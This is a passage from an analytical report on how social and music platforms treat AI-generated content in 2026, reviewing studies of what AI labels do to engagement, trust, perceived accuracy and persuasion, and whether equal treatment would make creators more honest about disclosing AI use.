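The table below lists the companies' stated rules as of early December 2026, except for Medium's, which date from spring 2025. None of these companies promises to ignore AI origin when ranking content or to give AI content equal reach.

| Platform | What wholly AI-generated content loses | Equal treatment it gets |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Nothing because of the label | Equal eligibility and label-blind ranking |
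| Instagram and Facebook | Nothing if labelled; recommendations if realistic and unlabelled | Equal eligibility |
| Spotify | Recommendations, if the artist is an AI Persona | Hosting and pay for all; label-blind ranking for AI credits on tracks |
| Deezer | Recommendations and editorial playlists | Hosting, and pay for genuine streams |
| Snapchat Spotlight | Recommendations | None in Spotlight |
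| Medium | Wider distribution and pay | Hosting |
| Tidal, from 9 December | Its place on the service | None |

### What 40 platforms' rules contained in 2025

*Governance of AI-Generated Content*, which researchers from the University of Chicago and Google presented at the CHI conference on human–computer interaction in April 2026, covers the rules of 40 popular social platforms just before most of these changes. The researchers took 20 platforms from an earlier study of moderation rules and 20 from a ranking of the most visited websites. Between April and June 2025, they used a program to collect 2,518 pages mentioning AI from the platforms' policies, help centres and blogs. Two researchers checked each page for relevance, which left 431 passages from 361 pages, and the team sorted the passages by type of rule.

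Of the 40 platforms, 27 had explicit rules for AI content. Most of those rules involved no special treatment:

| Kind of rule | Platforms |
|---|---|
| AI content must obey the rules that apply to everything else | 25 |
| Users must or should disclose AI content, or the platform labels it | 18 |
| Users get guidance on AI content or control over how much they see | 17 |
| The platform limits what its own AI tools produce or how users share it | 14 |
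| AI content faces extra limits on earning money | 6 |
| AI content faces extra limits on posting or sharing | 5 |

Medium and the audio platform SoundCloud appear in both of the last two rows, so nine platforms had such limits. Some limits were mild. The image library Pixabay only required uploaders to hold the rights to their AI images, and the art site DeviantArt only required a label on AI art for sale.

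The study describes only two platforms, Medium and Yelp, as relying on reduced reach to deal with AI content. The team thinks the platforms chose this approach because software cannot reliably detect AI text. Wrongly demoting a human writer's work does less damage than wrongly deleting it.

Thirteen platforms applied AI labels automatically in 2025, but researchers found only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let users appeal a wrong label. YouTube, Meta and Spotify have since announced ways to challenge mistakes, which matter more now that a label or a detection can cause a creator to lose recommendations.

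The study is a limited baseline for 2026. Its sample leaves out Snapchat, Spotify, Deezer, Tidal and Bandcamp, so it doesn't show how common exclusion already was among music services. It includes Instagram and Facebook, but their rules have since changed. In 2025 they threatened penalties for repeatedly failing to disclose AI content, whereas Meta now limits the reach of a single unlabelled post. The researchers also relied on what platforms had published, so a platform that demoted AI videos without disclosing it would count as having no rule.

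The researchers lean against parity. They recommend that platforms that pay creators check eligibility to "prevent profit from low-effort AI-generated content". This check concerns effort as well as origin, so a carefully made AI film could presumably pass it. But a parity mandate covering pay would still forbid the check unless the platform held human work to the same standard.

### Why platforms moved in the same direction

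Between June and December 2026, Tidal, Snap, Spotify and Meta tightened their rules on AI content, plausibly because their users wanted them to. Tidal's editor-in-chief, Tony Gervino, said in June that many of its customers would rather not encounter wholly AI-generated music or have it recommended to them (The Next Web, 2026). Platforms earn money by holding people's attention, so they have little reason to demote content their audiences enjoy. If this is why they changed their rules, a parity mandate would make them recommend content that many of their users would rather avoid.

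The evidence of demand is weaker than the companies suggest, though, at least for labelled content. Spotify and Instagram justified their August rules in almost the same words, saying that people dislike it when a profile "seems human, only to find out" that AI generated the person. That complaint is about deception, which a label addresses. Instagram accordingly does not reduce the reach of labelled profiles. Spotify withholds recommendations even after the badge has told listeners what they are hearing, so the complaint supports Instagram's rule better than Spotify's.

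In a Deezer survey reported by LexisNexis, many more respondents wanted AI music labelled than wanted to avoid it. Of those surveyed, 73% wanted to know when a service recommends an AI-generated track, 45% wanted filters and 40% said they would skip such songs. Deezer licenses its detection technology to other companies, so it would benefit if the industry adopted labelling. A platform could let listeners who want to avoid AI music hide it, and leave recommendations unchanged for everyone else.

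Listening figures can't settle the matter either. Robert Andersen, who leads Tidal's music business, argued that listeners would welcome the ban because 96% of AI-generated songs on the service get no plays. That figure means little without the equivalent for newly uploaded human songs, many of which also go unheard. On Deezer, fully AI-generated music makes up only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes this to the company's own exclusion of the tracks, "drastically limiting their organic reach", so the low share can't justify excluding them.

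Companies have other motives besides demand. On music services, AI tracks compete with human artists for royalties, so excluding them pleases the artists and labels whose catalogues the services depend on. As Boles points out, deleting them also saves Tidal the cost of storing and indexing millions of files that almost nobody plays. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, invest heavily in AI generators, and both keep labelled AI content eligible for recommendation. Commercial interest probably explains part of why they differ from platforms that exclude it, although Snap also has AI tools and still excludes wholly AI-generated videos.

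The platforms agree most closely on AI-assisted work. YouTube, Meta, Snap, Spotify and Tidal all let people use AI as one tool among several, and of the platforms above only Bandcamp, Stack Overflow and Yelp clearly extend a ban beyond wholly AI-generated content. A mandate that protected only AI-assisted posts would therefore change little now, though it would prevent platforms from tightening their rules later.

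Platforms have already shown that they can tighten their rules quickly. Early in 2026, Spotify said it did not penalise AI tracks, but in August it announced that it would not recommend a class of AI artists. Creators cannot withdraw their labels as easily. If YouTube dropped its promise not to use disclosures in ranking, its ranking system could use every disclosure creators have made since 2024.

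Tidal has come closest to using disclosure against the people who disclose. In June it told distributors that it expected them to identify AI-generated content before delivering it. In November it made that declaration a reason to refuse the track. An equal-treatment mandate in force since June would have prevented this, but it would also have required Tidal to keep accepting wholly AI-generated tracks when, by its own count, they made up 43% of everything it received.

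## What an AI label does to trust and engagement

A post can lose viewers because of its label even if the platform ignores the label, as in the earlier example of the fox video shown in rounds. The disclosure penalty is the trust, engagement or reach that content loses because it carries a label, whether the audience or the platform causes the loss. A parity mandate binds only platforms, so its value depends on how much of the penalty they cause.

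Researchers have mostly studied how audiences respond to AI labels, and they have measured four things. Some ask whether people think labelled content is accurate. Others measure trust in whoever posted it, or engagement (watching, liking, commenting and sharing). A few test persuasion, meaning whether the content changes anyone's mind. A label can lower one of these without changing another.

### Engagement in experiments

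The largest losses come from two online experiments. Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026), in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, showed Instagram profiles to 325 people in the first and 371 in the second. They recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and labelled the pictures as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Both AI labels made people feel less engaged and less willing to interact. Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, an article from Copenhagen Business School, gives the drop in emotional engagement compared with the human-created label:

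| Type of post | AI-enhanced | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional, such as a travel influencer's sunset | about 24 points | about 46 points |
| Informational, such as a product's new feature | about 13 points | about 27 points |

The 46-point gap probably overstates what a creator loses in practice. The comparison posts carried a label crediting a human, whereas the woman who filmed her fox on a phone would normally post the video with no label, so some of the gap may be a bonus for the human label. Participants also saw labels more prominently than many users do. Wessel told Sørensen that, by Meta's own figures, only about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels. Engaging presumably means tapping, so more people will have seen a label.

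The ratio between the columns is more useful than the absolute figures. AI-enhanced posts lost about half as much as AI-generated ones in both rows. If a platform uses one label for both, and viewers take it to mean that AI made everything, the photographer who removed a lamppost could lose roughly twice as much as she otherwise would. Even an accurate label may not help writers much. Raj, Berg and Seamans, whose abstract appears in National Affairs' *selling advice*, found that people rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped write it. The penalty persisted despite several interventions meant to reduce it.

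When Seeger and colleagues revealed AI enhancement only after people had seen an emotional post, the loss shrank by about 13 points. Delaying the disclosure did not reduce the loss for fully AI-generated posts. Wessel's explanation is that people may feel misled when they learn late that AI made the whole post. Creators of deepfakes in Europe can't delay disclosure this way, because Article 50 requires a perceptible label by the time people first encounter the content.

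In *The Paradox of AI Content Labeling*, Gong, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 760 participants and found that ambiguous labels made people avoid content more than clear labels or no label did. They attribute this to discomfort at conflicting information. If the result carries over to real feeds, a label such as China's "suspected AI-generated" could make people avoid a creator's post more than a label that plainly says AI made it.

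Other experiments found little or no loss. According to *Unspectacular Feed*, Wittenberg and colleagues found that a label stating only that AI made a post barely changed people's intention to engage with it, while a warning that the post could mislead did more to discourage sharing. The Decision Lab's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes a short-video study in which disclosure raised engagement but lowered perceived quality. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent for emotional posts from individual creators, but much less consistent for other content.

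### Engagement on live platforms

Survey answers about which posts people would like or share are a rough guide to what they do online. Data from live platforms should therefore carry more weight, but there isn't much of it.

*Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared the response to TikTok posts before and after TikTok made disclosure of AI content mandatory. The 2026 version covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' summary, *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*. Posts with the disclosure got 7–8% fewer likes and about 7% less combined engagement. This loss is far smaller than the experiments with Instagram profiles would suggest.

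Creators decide whether to disclose, and a post's likes depend partly on how many people TikTok shows it to, so the field data alone can't show that the audience's reaction caused the loss. But engagement also fell in the eight experiments that Carney and colleagues ran alongside the field study, where no ranking system decided who saw a post. They tested several explanations and rejected worries about quality, wariness of artificial content and a general dislike of AI. They concluded that disclosure weakens the parasocial connection, the one-sided emotional bond that followers feel with a creator, partly because followers think the creator made less effort. Participants rated the effort 15.6% lower and felt 14.5% less connected.

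*The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a field experiment, which avoids the problem of creators choosing their own labels. The experiment covered more than 1.8 million consumers and tested virtual influencers, computer-generated characters who promote products. Disclosing that the character was AI reduced link clicks and three-second video plays, especially for highly realistic characters. Someone who leaves within three seconds has hardly seen enough to judge the video, so at least some of this loss is a reaction to the disclosure itself. However, people may be less forgiving of AI characters in marketing than in other content.

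*The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2025) compared categories where AI videos were common with categories where they were rare, before and after a large video platform introduced a disclosure policy. Plays and likes for AI videos generally fell. But AI videos with a label got more engagement than those without one, whether the creator or the platform had added the label.

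Li and colleagues suggest that an open label eases distrust, but creators who label may simply make better videos. They call their findings preliminary and leave that kind of problem to future work. The same doubt applies to the finding that labelled and unlabelled AI videos on TikTok got similar engagement. Stanusch and colleagues report that creators had applied all but one of the labels in that sample, so the comparison was between creators who disclose and creators who don't, not between the same video with and without a label.

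*An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* (Deng and Qian, 2026) describes a planned trial on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, that would have come closer to settling the matter. The trial would divide 1,000 users among five groups. One group would see human answers, another would see unlabelled AI answers, and the other three would see AI answers, each with a different label: purely AI-generated, revised by a person, or backed by references. Comparing the unlabelled AI answers with those labelled purely AI-generated would isolate the label's effect on clicks and likes, and the group shown the human-revision label would show whether crediting human revision recovers any lost engagement. Fieldwork was due to end on 30 April 2026, but in May the trial registry still listed the study as "in development", with no results.

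### Perceived accuracy

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports the experiment with the best sample. Its 3,861 participants came from a panel recruited from random British addresses, so they represent the adult population much better than volunteers from a survey website would. In mid-2024 they all read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half, the page ended with an AI icon and a sentence attributing the report to ChatGPT.

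The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the range. It also lowered interest in learning more about the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. Both groups read the same text, so the label changed how accurate people thought it was without giving them any information about the facts in it.

Much of this effect may have come from unfamiliarity with generative AI. Before the article, Wang and colleagues gave half the participants a short, neutral explanation of the technology and its use in news. They expected this to make the label more damaging, but it reduced the damage by 0.160 points. Together with the average effect, that implies a loss of about 0.24 points among people who hadn't read the explanation and 0.08 among people who had. About half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI at the time. Far more people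 use it now, so the British figure could well be smaller today, but people have also had two more years to see AI get things wrong. A new survey would be needed to confirm any change.

Viewers had better reason for doubt in a second accuracy experiment. *Implied Authenticity Effect*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 mock posts in April 2025. Six were real news photographs and six were AI-made or AI-altered images, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag, which he never did. Participants judged whether each event had really happened. An "AI-generated" label lowered an image's rating by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread). A "Misleading" label lowered ratings by almost exactly the same amount, so people seem to have treated both labels as a general reason for caution.

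These two experiments have opposite implications for policy. The German participants became better at spotting false images, while the British ones became more doubtful of a text even though the label did not change its accuracy. *Unspectacular Feed* summarises work by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which the same label reduced belief in false claims illustrated with generated images but also made people more sceptical of true claims illustrated that way.

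### What unlabelled posts gain

Labels also affect how people judge the unlabelled posts around them. In the German experiment, people who had seen some labels rated unlabelled images 0.019 points more authentic than people who had seen none did. A label also lowered the rating of the image it was on by 0.09 points, so the total gap between labelled and unlabelled images was about 0.11 points.

Most of the gain seems to go to real photographs, which would be harmless or even welcome. Pawelczyk and colleagues found a smaller rise of 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, which could have been due to chance, but their sample was too small to show with confidence whether the effects on real and AI images differ. The worry is that many AI images go unlabelled. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) examined Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and found platform-applied labels on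 only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. If people take a missing label as a sign of authenticity, creators who hide their use of AI may benefit a little each time another creator discloses it.

### Trust in the person who discloses

Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments on whether disclosing AI use changes how far people trust whoever discloses it. *Unspectacular Feed* reports that trust fell under both voluntary and mandatory disclosure, even though a creator who has to tick a box reveals less about herself than one who volunteers the information. Creators therefore can't count on Article 50 to make disclosure harmless by requiring it of everybody.

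More detailed labels don't necessarily help. *Unspectacular Feed* also describes an experiment in which news readers said they preferred detailed disclosures covering AI use, human oversight and accountability. When shown these disclosures, they checked sources more but reported less trust and subscribed less.

*AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a loss of trust leads people to turn away from a news outlet. In the experiment, 2,870 British adults read the same article from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. It appeared with either a press photograph, with or without a credit, or a closely matched AI image, with or without a label. Participants could then sign up for the site's newsletter, and between 36.5% and 39.3% of each group did. Readers who saw the labelled AI image rated the outlet slightly lower than those who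 saw the credited photograph, but this had no visible effect on sign-ups. The experiment would have missed differences in sign-ups smaller than about 5.5 percentage points.

Many readers did not take in the label. Only 51.6% of those who saw the AI image with a label directly beneath it later said it was AI-generated. Of those who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47.2% also thought it was AI-generated. A label with so little effect on what readers believe is unlikely to change many of their decisions.

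People who believed the picture was AI signed up about 10 points less often. Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive behaviour. They may be right, but this is the weakest part of the study because they could randomise the picture and the label, not what people believed. A reader who distrusts the media may both suspect fake pictures and decline newsletters, which would produce the same gap even if the belief itself had no effect. They also report that AI images raised sign-ups among people who misidentified the source and lowered them among people who got it right. This is the same gap, because people who misidentified the AI image thought it was real, and people who misidentified the photograph thought it was AI.

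### Persuasion

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) analysed responses from 1,601 Americans recruited through Prolific in July 2024. Each read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as paying college athletes or allowing drug imports. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and gave a third no information about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

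The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed that effect by only 0.11 points, and the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 1.73 to a gain of 1.96. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the label removed up to about 18% of the persuasive effect. In the AI group, 94.6% of participants believed the label, which rules out the problem in the newsletter study. Labels also did not significantly change judgments of accuracy or willingness to share. Among older participants, however, support rose about three points less when the label named an AI than when it named a human expert.

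Two features of the design probably helped the AI. The label described the model as an expert, a claim few creators could put on a post. The messages were also calm and full of evidence, a style in which people may care least about who is speaking. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty for AI writing that sounds more personal. Still, Wang and colleagues also found in the British survey that an ordinary ChatGPT label didn't change support for basic income, even though it lowered the article's perceived accuracy.

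### Why these results fit together

A small loss of credibility has to pass through several steps before it can change an opinion, so its final effect is small. If persuasion fell in exact proportion to perceived accuracy, and a label cut perceived accuracy by 5%, a message that would have moved readers 9.74 points would move them 9.25. Gallegos and colleagues could not have detected a difference of half a point, so the British finding that labels lower perceived accuracy is consistent with the American finding of no detectable loss of persuasion.

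Another explanation, from Wang and colleagues, is that interest is a quick reaction to an article, whereas support for a policy rests on firm views. That may be true for basic income, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose topics on which few people have firm views, and the label made no difference there either.

The more important factor is probably that engagement and persuasion depend on different things. People like and share posts partly because they feel close to the person who made them, and a label can damage that feeling even when they think the post is good. An argument about drug imports is just as persuasive coming from a stranger. This would also explain why informational posts lost less engagement than emotional ones in the Instagram experiments.

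A label can still reduce the influence of a message by reducing the number of people who read it. The persuasion experiment showed participants the message in a survey, but people scrolling a feed can skip a post when they see the label. If a tenth fewer people read a post and it persuades each remaining reader as much as before, its total persuasive effect falls by a tenth. The loss of engagement then matters for politics as well as for creators' incomes.

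*Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute (HAI) on the experiment, suggests that policymakers explore measures beyond labels, including "deamplification of AI-generated content", because labels alone may not protect people from manipulation. Most forms of a parity mandate would prohibit platforms from demoting labelled posts in this way. The experiment gives only modest support for deamplification, because a misleading message that persuades equally well under a human byline is a reason to act against misleading messages, whoever wrote them.

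### How much of the penalty a parity mandate could remove

None of these studies measures how much of the loss comes from the audience and how much from the platform, and the split surely differs between platforms. On Snapchat's Spotlight or Deezer, the platform causes most of the loss, because a video or song that can't be recommended loses far more than the 7–8% of likes measured on TikTok. A mandate for equal eligibility would restore much of that.

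If a platform keeps YouTube's promise to ignore disclosures, audiences cause almost all of the loss from the label, and requiring label-blind ranking would change nothing. The loss could still be substantial. In the earlier six-round example, a 7.5% drop in engagement would cut the fox video's total audience by 21%, to about 8,900.

Platforms can influence how audiences react to AI labels because they choose the label's size, position and often its wording. Wessel argues that many platforms deliberately make labels easy to overlook, which protects engagement but reduces transparency. If a mandate covered only ranking, a company that wanted to discourage AI videos could still put viewers off by placing a large, vaguely alarming notice on each one. Lawmakers could prevent this by limiting platforms to a standard label, such as the EU's icon, or an equally neutral one.

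AI labels reduce an article's audience partly by making people wrongly doubt accurate information. *Unspectacular Feed* reports that Altay and Gilardi linked people's distrust of AI-labelled headlines to an assumption that AI had done everything. When people doubt an accurate article because of its label, a ranker that learns from engagement then hides it from others who would have judged it correctly.

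Changing the ranking is a poor remedy for this because a ranking system can't distinguish mistaken doubt from justified doubt. The German participants who doubted the Tyson picture were right, and raising every labelled post by the average loss would boost that fake along with the accurate article. Labels that state whether AI wrote a report or only translated it address the mistake more directly, and the British result suggests that a short explanation of how newsrooms use AI can also help.

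### Is it reasonable to read a label as a sign of low effort?

Much of the remaining loss may reflect reasonable judgments by viewers. Generating a video usually takes less work than filming one, so a viewer who values the work has good reason to treat the label as evidence of low effort. Suppose 80 of every 100 labelled videos took their creators a few minutes and 20 took days. Someone who scrolls past all of them is right about effort 80 times out of 100, which is decent accuracy for a decision made in a second. No law should stop people from scrolling past labelled videos, and requiring equal reach would in effect be an attempt to cancel out those choices.

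The creators of the other 20 videos are penalised for something that is true only of the rest. One artist interviewed for *Unspectacular Feed* recalled a backlash against an animator who had used AI only to calibrate colours in post-production. People who thought the animator had done little were reacting to a label that hid most of the work. Carney and colleagues found that disclosures that signal more effort reduce the loss. Science Says reports that the loss disappeared when the AI tool seemed complex to use, as with Photoshop's neural filters. This is good evidence that many viewers object to apparent laziness more than to AI. But creators can easily exaggerate their effort, and once enough of them do, viewers will stop believing these claims.

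A lack of human effort is also a better reason to skip some posts than others. People who follow a travel influencer partly to feel they know her lose something real if a model generated the sunset in her post. But effort hardly matters to people looking up a bus timetable or a summary of a new law, because they need the information to be correct.

The argument from effort is a weak reason for platforms to add a penalty of their own. If viewers already skip labelled videos because they seem lazy, the engagement data reflects that, and a ranker that also lowers the score for the label counts the same judgment twice. The penalty also applies equally to the 20 careful videos and the 80 careless ones, whereas a label-blind ranker would raise a careful one as soon as its first viewers stayed to watch. Before anyone has seen a video, however, the label does help predict whether people will like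 it. A label-blind rule would therefore make the platform's first guess slightly worse, and some early viewers would see a video they would rather have missed.

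## Whether equal treatment makes creators more honest about AI

The strongest practical argument for requiring equal treatment is that it would help keep labels reliable. Labels depend largely on creators' honesty. If labelling reduces a work's reach, creators have a reason to hide their use of AI, and if many do, viewers learn little from the labels that remain. The law should therefore stop platforms from penalising creators for labelling their work.

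### When disclosure pays

Suppose the man who generated the fox video cares only about how many people see it. He can label it, or he can post it without a label and hope the platform doesn't notice. If p is the chance that the platform catches him, labelling pays when

reach if labelled ≥ (1 − p) × reach if hidden + p × reach if caught.

Say the video would reach 100 people if nobody learned that AI made it, and 20 if the platform caught it. Hiding is then worth 100 − 80p on average. How high p must be depends on what the label costs:

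| Who penalises the label | Reach if labelled | Labelling pays once p reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Only the audience | 80 | 25% |
| The audience, and the platform demotes | 40 | 75% |
| The platform excludes labelled videos | 0 | Never |

In the last row, even a creator who is certain to be caught does better by hiding the use of AI, because hiding it still brings 20 viewers and labelling it brings none. Snapchat's Spotlight comes close to this case because it won't recommend wholly AI-generated videos.

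The figure of 80 is plausible, since a 7.5% drop in engagement cut the fox video's audience by 21% in the earlier six-round example. Parity cannot raise 80 to 100 because it doesn't bind viewers, so no ranking rule can remove the whole audience loss from labelling. Parity does move the creator from the second row to the first, which cuts the detection rate needed for honesty from 75% to 25%. A creator who thinks only of reach will hide his AI use under either rule if platforms catch fewer than a quarter of hidden videos, and will label it under either rule if they catch more than three quarters.

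Some creators will label their AI videos even if it loses them viewers, out of conscience or because the law requires it. Demotion hurts these creators most. If platforms catch a third of unlabelled AI videos, an honest creator on a platform that demotes labelled ones gets 40 viewers, while a dishonest creator averages 73. Under equal treatment, the honest creator gets 80.

### How often platforms catch hidden AI use

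On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten popular AI tools to generate realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted the 17 files from an empty account with standard settings and checked for automatic labels a day later. Instagram had labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17 and X 7 of 17. YouTube, which received only the videos, had labelled 5 of 8. The rates for TikTok, X and YouTube fall between 25% and 75%, the range where equal treatment could change a creator's decision, while Instagram's rate of 82% is above it.

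The test was small, but it fits a trend. In a similar test in October 2025, the news outlet Indicator posted 516 AI images and videos on five platforms and found correct labels on only 169. When Indicator repeated the test in March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of its posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Part of Instagram's jump since then may come from a different mix of files, because Indicator used only Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and Meta's did not seem to attach C2PA records.

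Platforms also miss AI marks they could read. According to IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta records a picture's AI origin in a different metadata field, which the other platforms apparently don't check.

These tests probably overstate p for anyone trying to hide their use of AI. Of the 17 files that Rijsbosch and colleagues posted, 15 carried a detectable mark, and the researchers left the marks in place. Platforms also remove marks themselves. When the researchers downloaded their own posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's verification tools can read. If someone downloads the fox video from one platform and uploads it to another, the second platform may not recognise it as AI-generated.

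The figure is lower for real posts. Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on 14 of 43 deepfakes, about a third, in posts on subjects such as war and floods. The 14 include any labels that creators added, because X and YouTube don't reliably show who applied a label. In a wider sample from Instagram and TikTok, creators had added about 40% of the labels. If the same held for the 14, platforms caught about 22% of the deepfakes whose creators said nothing. At that rate, a creator who hides AI use can expect about 82 viewers, slightly more than the 80 that parity offers. With so few posts, the true rate could easily be on either side of 25%, and the researchers may have missed the most convincing fakes.

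### Why labels go missing

The most detailed check of individual labels suggests that many creators leave them off for ordinary reasons rather than to protect their reach, which is the motive assumed in the argument for parity.

For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Kuipers (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, collected 12,315 videos with hashtags such as #ai and #aiart. Labels appeared on 37% of the TikTok videos and 52% of the YouTube Shorts. Kuipers then examined 308 videos from each platform, half of them labelled, and compared each with the platform's own rules:

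| | TikTok | YouTube Shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Label present and required | 151 | 49 |
| Label present but not required | 3 | 105 |
| Label missing but required | 74 | 29 |
| No label and none required | 80 | 125 |

TikTok's labels were almost always correct, and creators had applied about 96% of them across the full dataset. People know whether they used AI, so their declarations are more precise than a detector's guesses. But many videos that need a label don't have one. Kuipers reports that 67% of the TikTok videos that needed a label had one, but the sample contained a higher share of labelled videos than TikTok does, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to about 54%.

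Two thirds of the labels on YouTube were unnecessary. Nearly all of these were on clearly unrealistic videos, which YouTube exempts from labelling. The labels were accurate, but they got viewers used to seeing notices they didn't need.

TikTok requires labels on clearly unrealistic AI content, and 85% of its missing labels belonged on such videos. Creators gain little by hiding that AI made an obvious fantasy, and these creators had also added an AI hashtag, so most of them probably didn't know the rule or didn't bother to follow it. Equal ranking would not have reminded them to label their videos, though a clearer question at upload might have.

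Creators who labelled their videos did not appear to lose viewers either. Kuipers found only negligible differences in likes, comments and shares per view. Labelled TikTok videos had slightly more views than unlabelled ones, the only difference large enough to count as a small effect. This doesn't show that labels are harmless, because creators chose which videos to label, and YouTube showed the label in the player on only 0.8% of its labelled videos.

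The deepfakes on war and politics look more like concealment. Of the 43, only one mentioned AI in its caption, and Rijsbosch and colleagues also found fabricated segments inside longer compilations of other footage. Parity would do little here, because a fake battle scene works only if viewers believe it. Their reaction to a label may destroy nearly all of its value to the creator, however the platform ranks the post. Parity could persuade only creators who have something to lose and no need to deceive, such as a travel channel that generates some of its landscapes.

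Labels also depend less on creators' honesty than they used to. Creators had applied nearly all the TikTok labels in Kuipers' data from early 2025, but only 37% of those Rijsbosch and colleagues found in August 2026. The two samples differ, but the change is too large for that to explain all of it. However, most automatic labels rely on marks that a determined creator can remove.

Platforms could show how creators respond when the disadvantages of labelling change, but their published figures don't. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) counts more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and more than 330 million on Instagram between 1 and 29 October 2024. It includes only items whose label somebody saw or tapped, and Meta warns that its methods were still changing. Meta doesn't say how many labels came from creators, how many were wrong, or how much AI content had no label. On Instagram,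 people saw labels more than a trillion times and acted on them about 60 million times. That rate of 0.006% is presumably the source of the figure Wessel gave, although it is a share of views, not users.

### A model of creators who can hide

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) formally models the choice between labelling and hiding AI use. A platform first decides whether to require creators to declare AI use, and sets a penalty for those it catches hiding it. Each creator then makes one item, either by hand, with declared AI use, or with hidden AI use. Viewers then respond, and the platform takes a share of the revenue.

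A handmade item has a quality of 1. An AI item has a quality of v, which may be higher or lower, and costs less to make. Viewers value a labelled AI item at only a fraction f of its quality. This fraction differs between creators and is low where people care about authenticity. If the platform exposes a hidden item, viewers also lose trust in its creator, which multiplies the value by a further factor k. Labelling then beats hiding when

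f × v ≥ (1 − p) × v + p × (f × k × v − penalty).

This is the earlier condition in different symbols, where f × v is the reach if labelled and the last bracket is the reach if caught.

The platform in this model never demotes an item for its label, so the model already has parity, yet some creators still hide their use of AI. In their illustrations, Wu and colleagues set the detection rate at 60% and k at 0.8. With those values and no penalty, creators are better off labelling only if they keep at least 77% of their item's value after viewers see the label. Wu and colleagues spread this share, f, evenly between 0 and 1, so 23% of creators would label.

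The platform's most profitable penalty for hiding AI use changes as AI improves. While AI content is fairly weak, the platform sets the penalty high enough that nobody hides their AI use. When AI gets better, that penalty would also drive away good AI content, so the platform lowers it and tolerates some concealment. Once AI is good enough that nobody makes anything by hand, the platform removes the penalty, and creators label or hide their AI use as they please. If AI is also very cheap, the change is abrupt.

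Requiring creators to disclose AI use is more profitable for platforms than relying on detection alone only when AI is moderately good and saves creators a moderate amount. Creators as a group always earn less under mandatory disclosure. The requirement always increases the proportion of AI content that viewers can recognise, but it raises the average quality of content only when AI's work is worse than people's.

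In one result, better detection lowers the platform's profit once AI content is valuable enough, because viewers discount popular items that are identified as AI-made. The platform then has a financial reason to neglect detection, which weakens the case for relying on platforms to keep creators honest.

Platforms have so far increased enforcement, whereas the model concludes that it falls. Video generators improved greatly in 2026, but automatic labelling also improved, and in December Meta introduced penalties for hiding AI use. AI content may still be in the model's middle range, since many viewers dislike it. The model also omits labelling laws, advertisers, and users who leave because their feeds are full of AI content. Its conclusion is best treated as a warning about incentives, since it does not match what companies did this year.

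### Human work with an AI label

Wu and colleagues assume that a detector is equally accurate on human and AI content, so at 60% accuracy it would wrongly flag 40% of human posts. Their model removes that problem by assuming that appeals are free and always succeed, but in practice creators have to notice the label, find the form and wait.

Meta's system has mislabelled images from the start. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) shows a photograph of the Galata Tower in Istanbul that was tagged "Made with AI" because somebody had used an AI tool in Photoshop to remove a speck of dust. According to heise's *Meta labels real photos as AI-generated*, the former White House photographer Pete Souza got the label on a real photograph while realistic AI images went without one. After photographers complained, Meta changed the wording to "AI info"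 in July 2024, but PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) reports that Meta didn't at first change which images got the tag.

Creators still report incorrect AI labels. gen-ai.news' *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) describes users who got the label after removing a background in the design program Canva, while fully generated pictures went unlabelled. YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (August 2026) reported that systems at TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Substack had flagged creators who avoid AI on principle and see the label as a "scarlet letter". These complaints don't establish an error rate, and outsiders can't easily measure one. Rijsbosch and colleagues came across five labelled posts in which they could not find clear signs of AI, and could not tell whether the labels were wrong or they had missed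 the signs.

False labels are a reason for equal treatment whatever anyone's motives. A photographer whose work is wrongly flagged as AI by software still suffers from her viewers' reaction, but a platform that ignores labels in ranking doesn't add to the harm by ranking her work lower.

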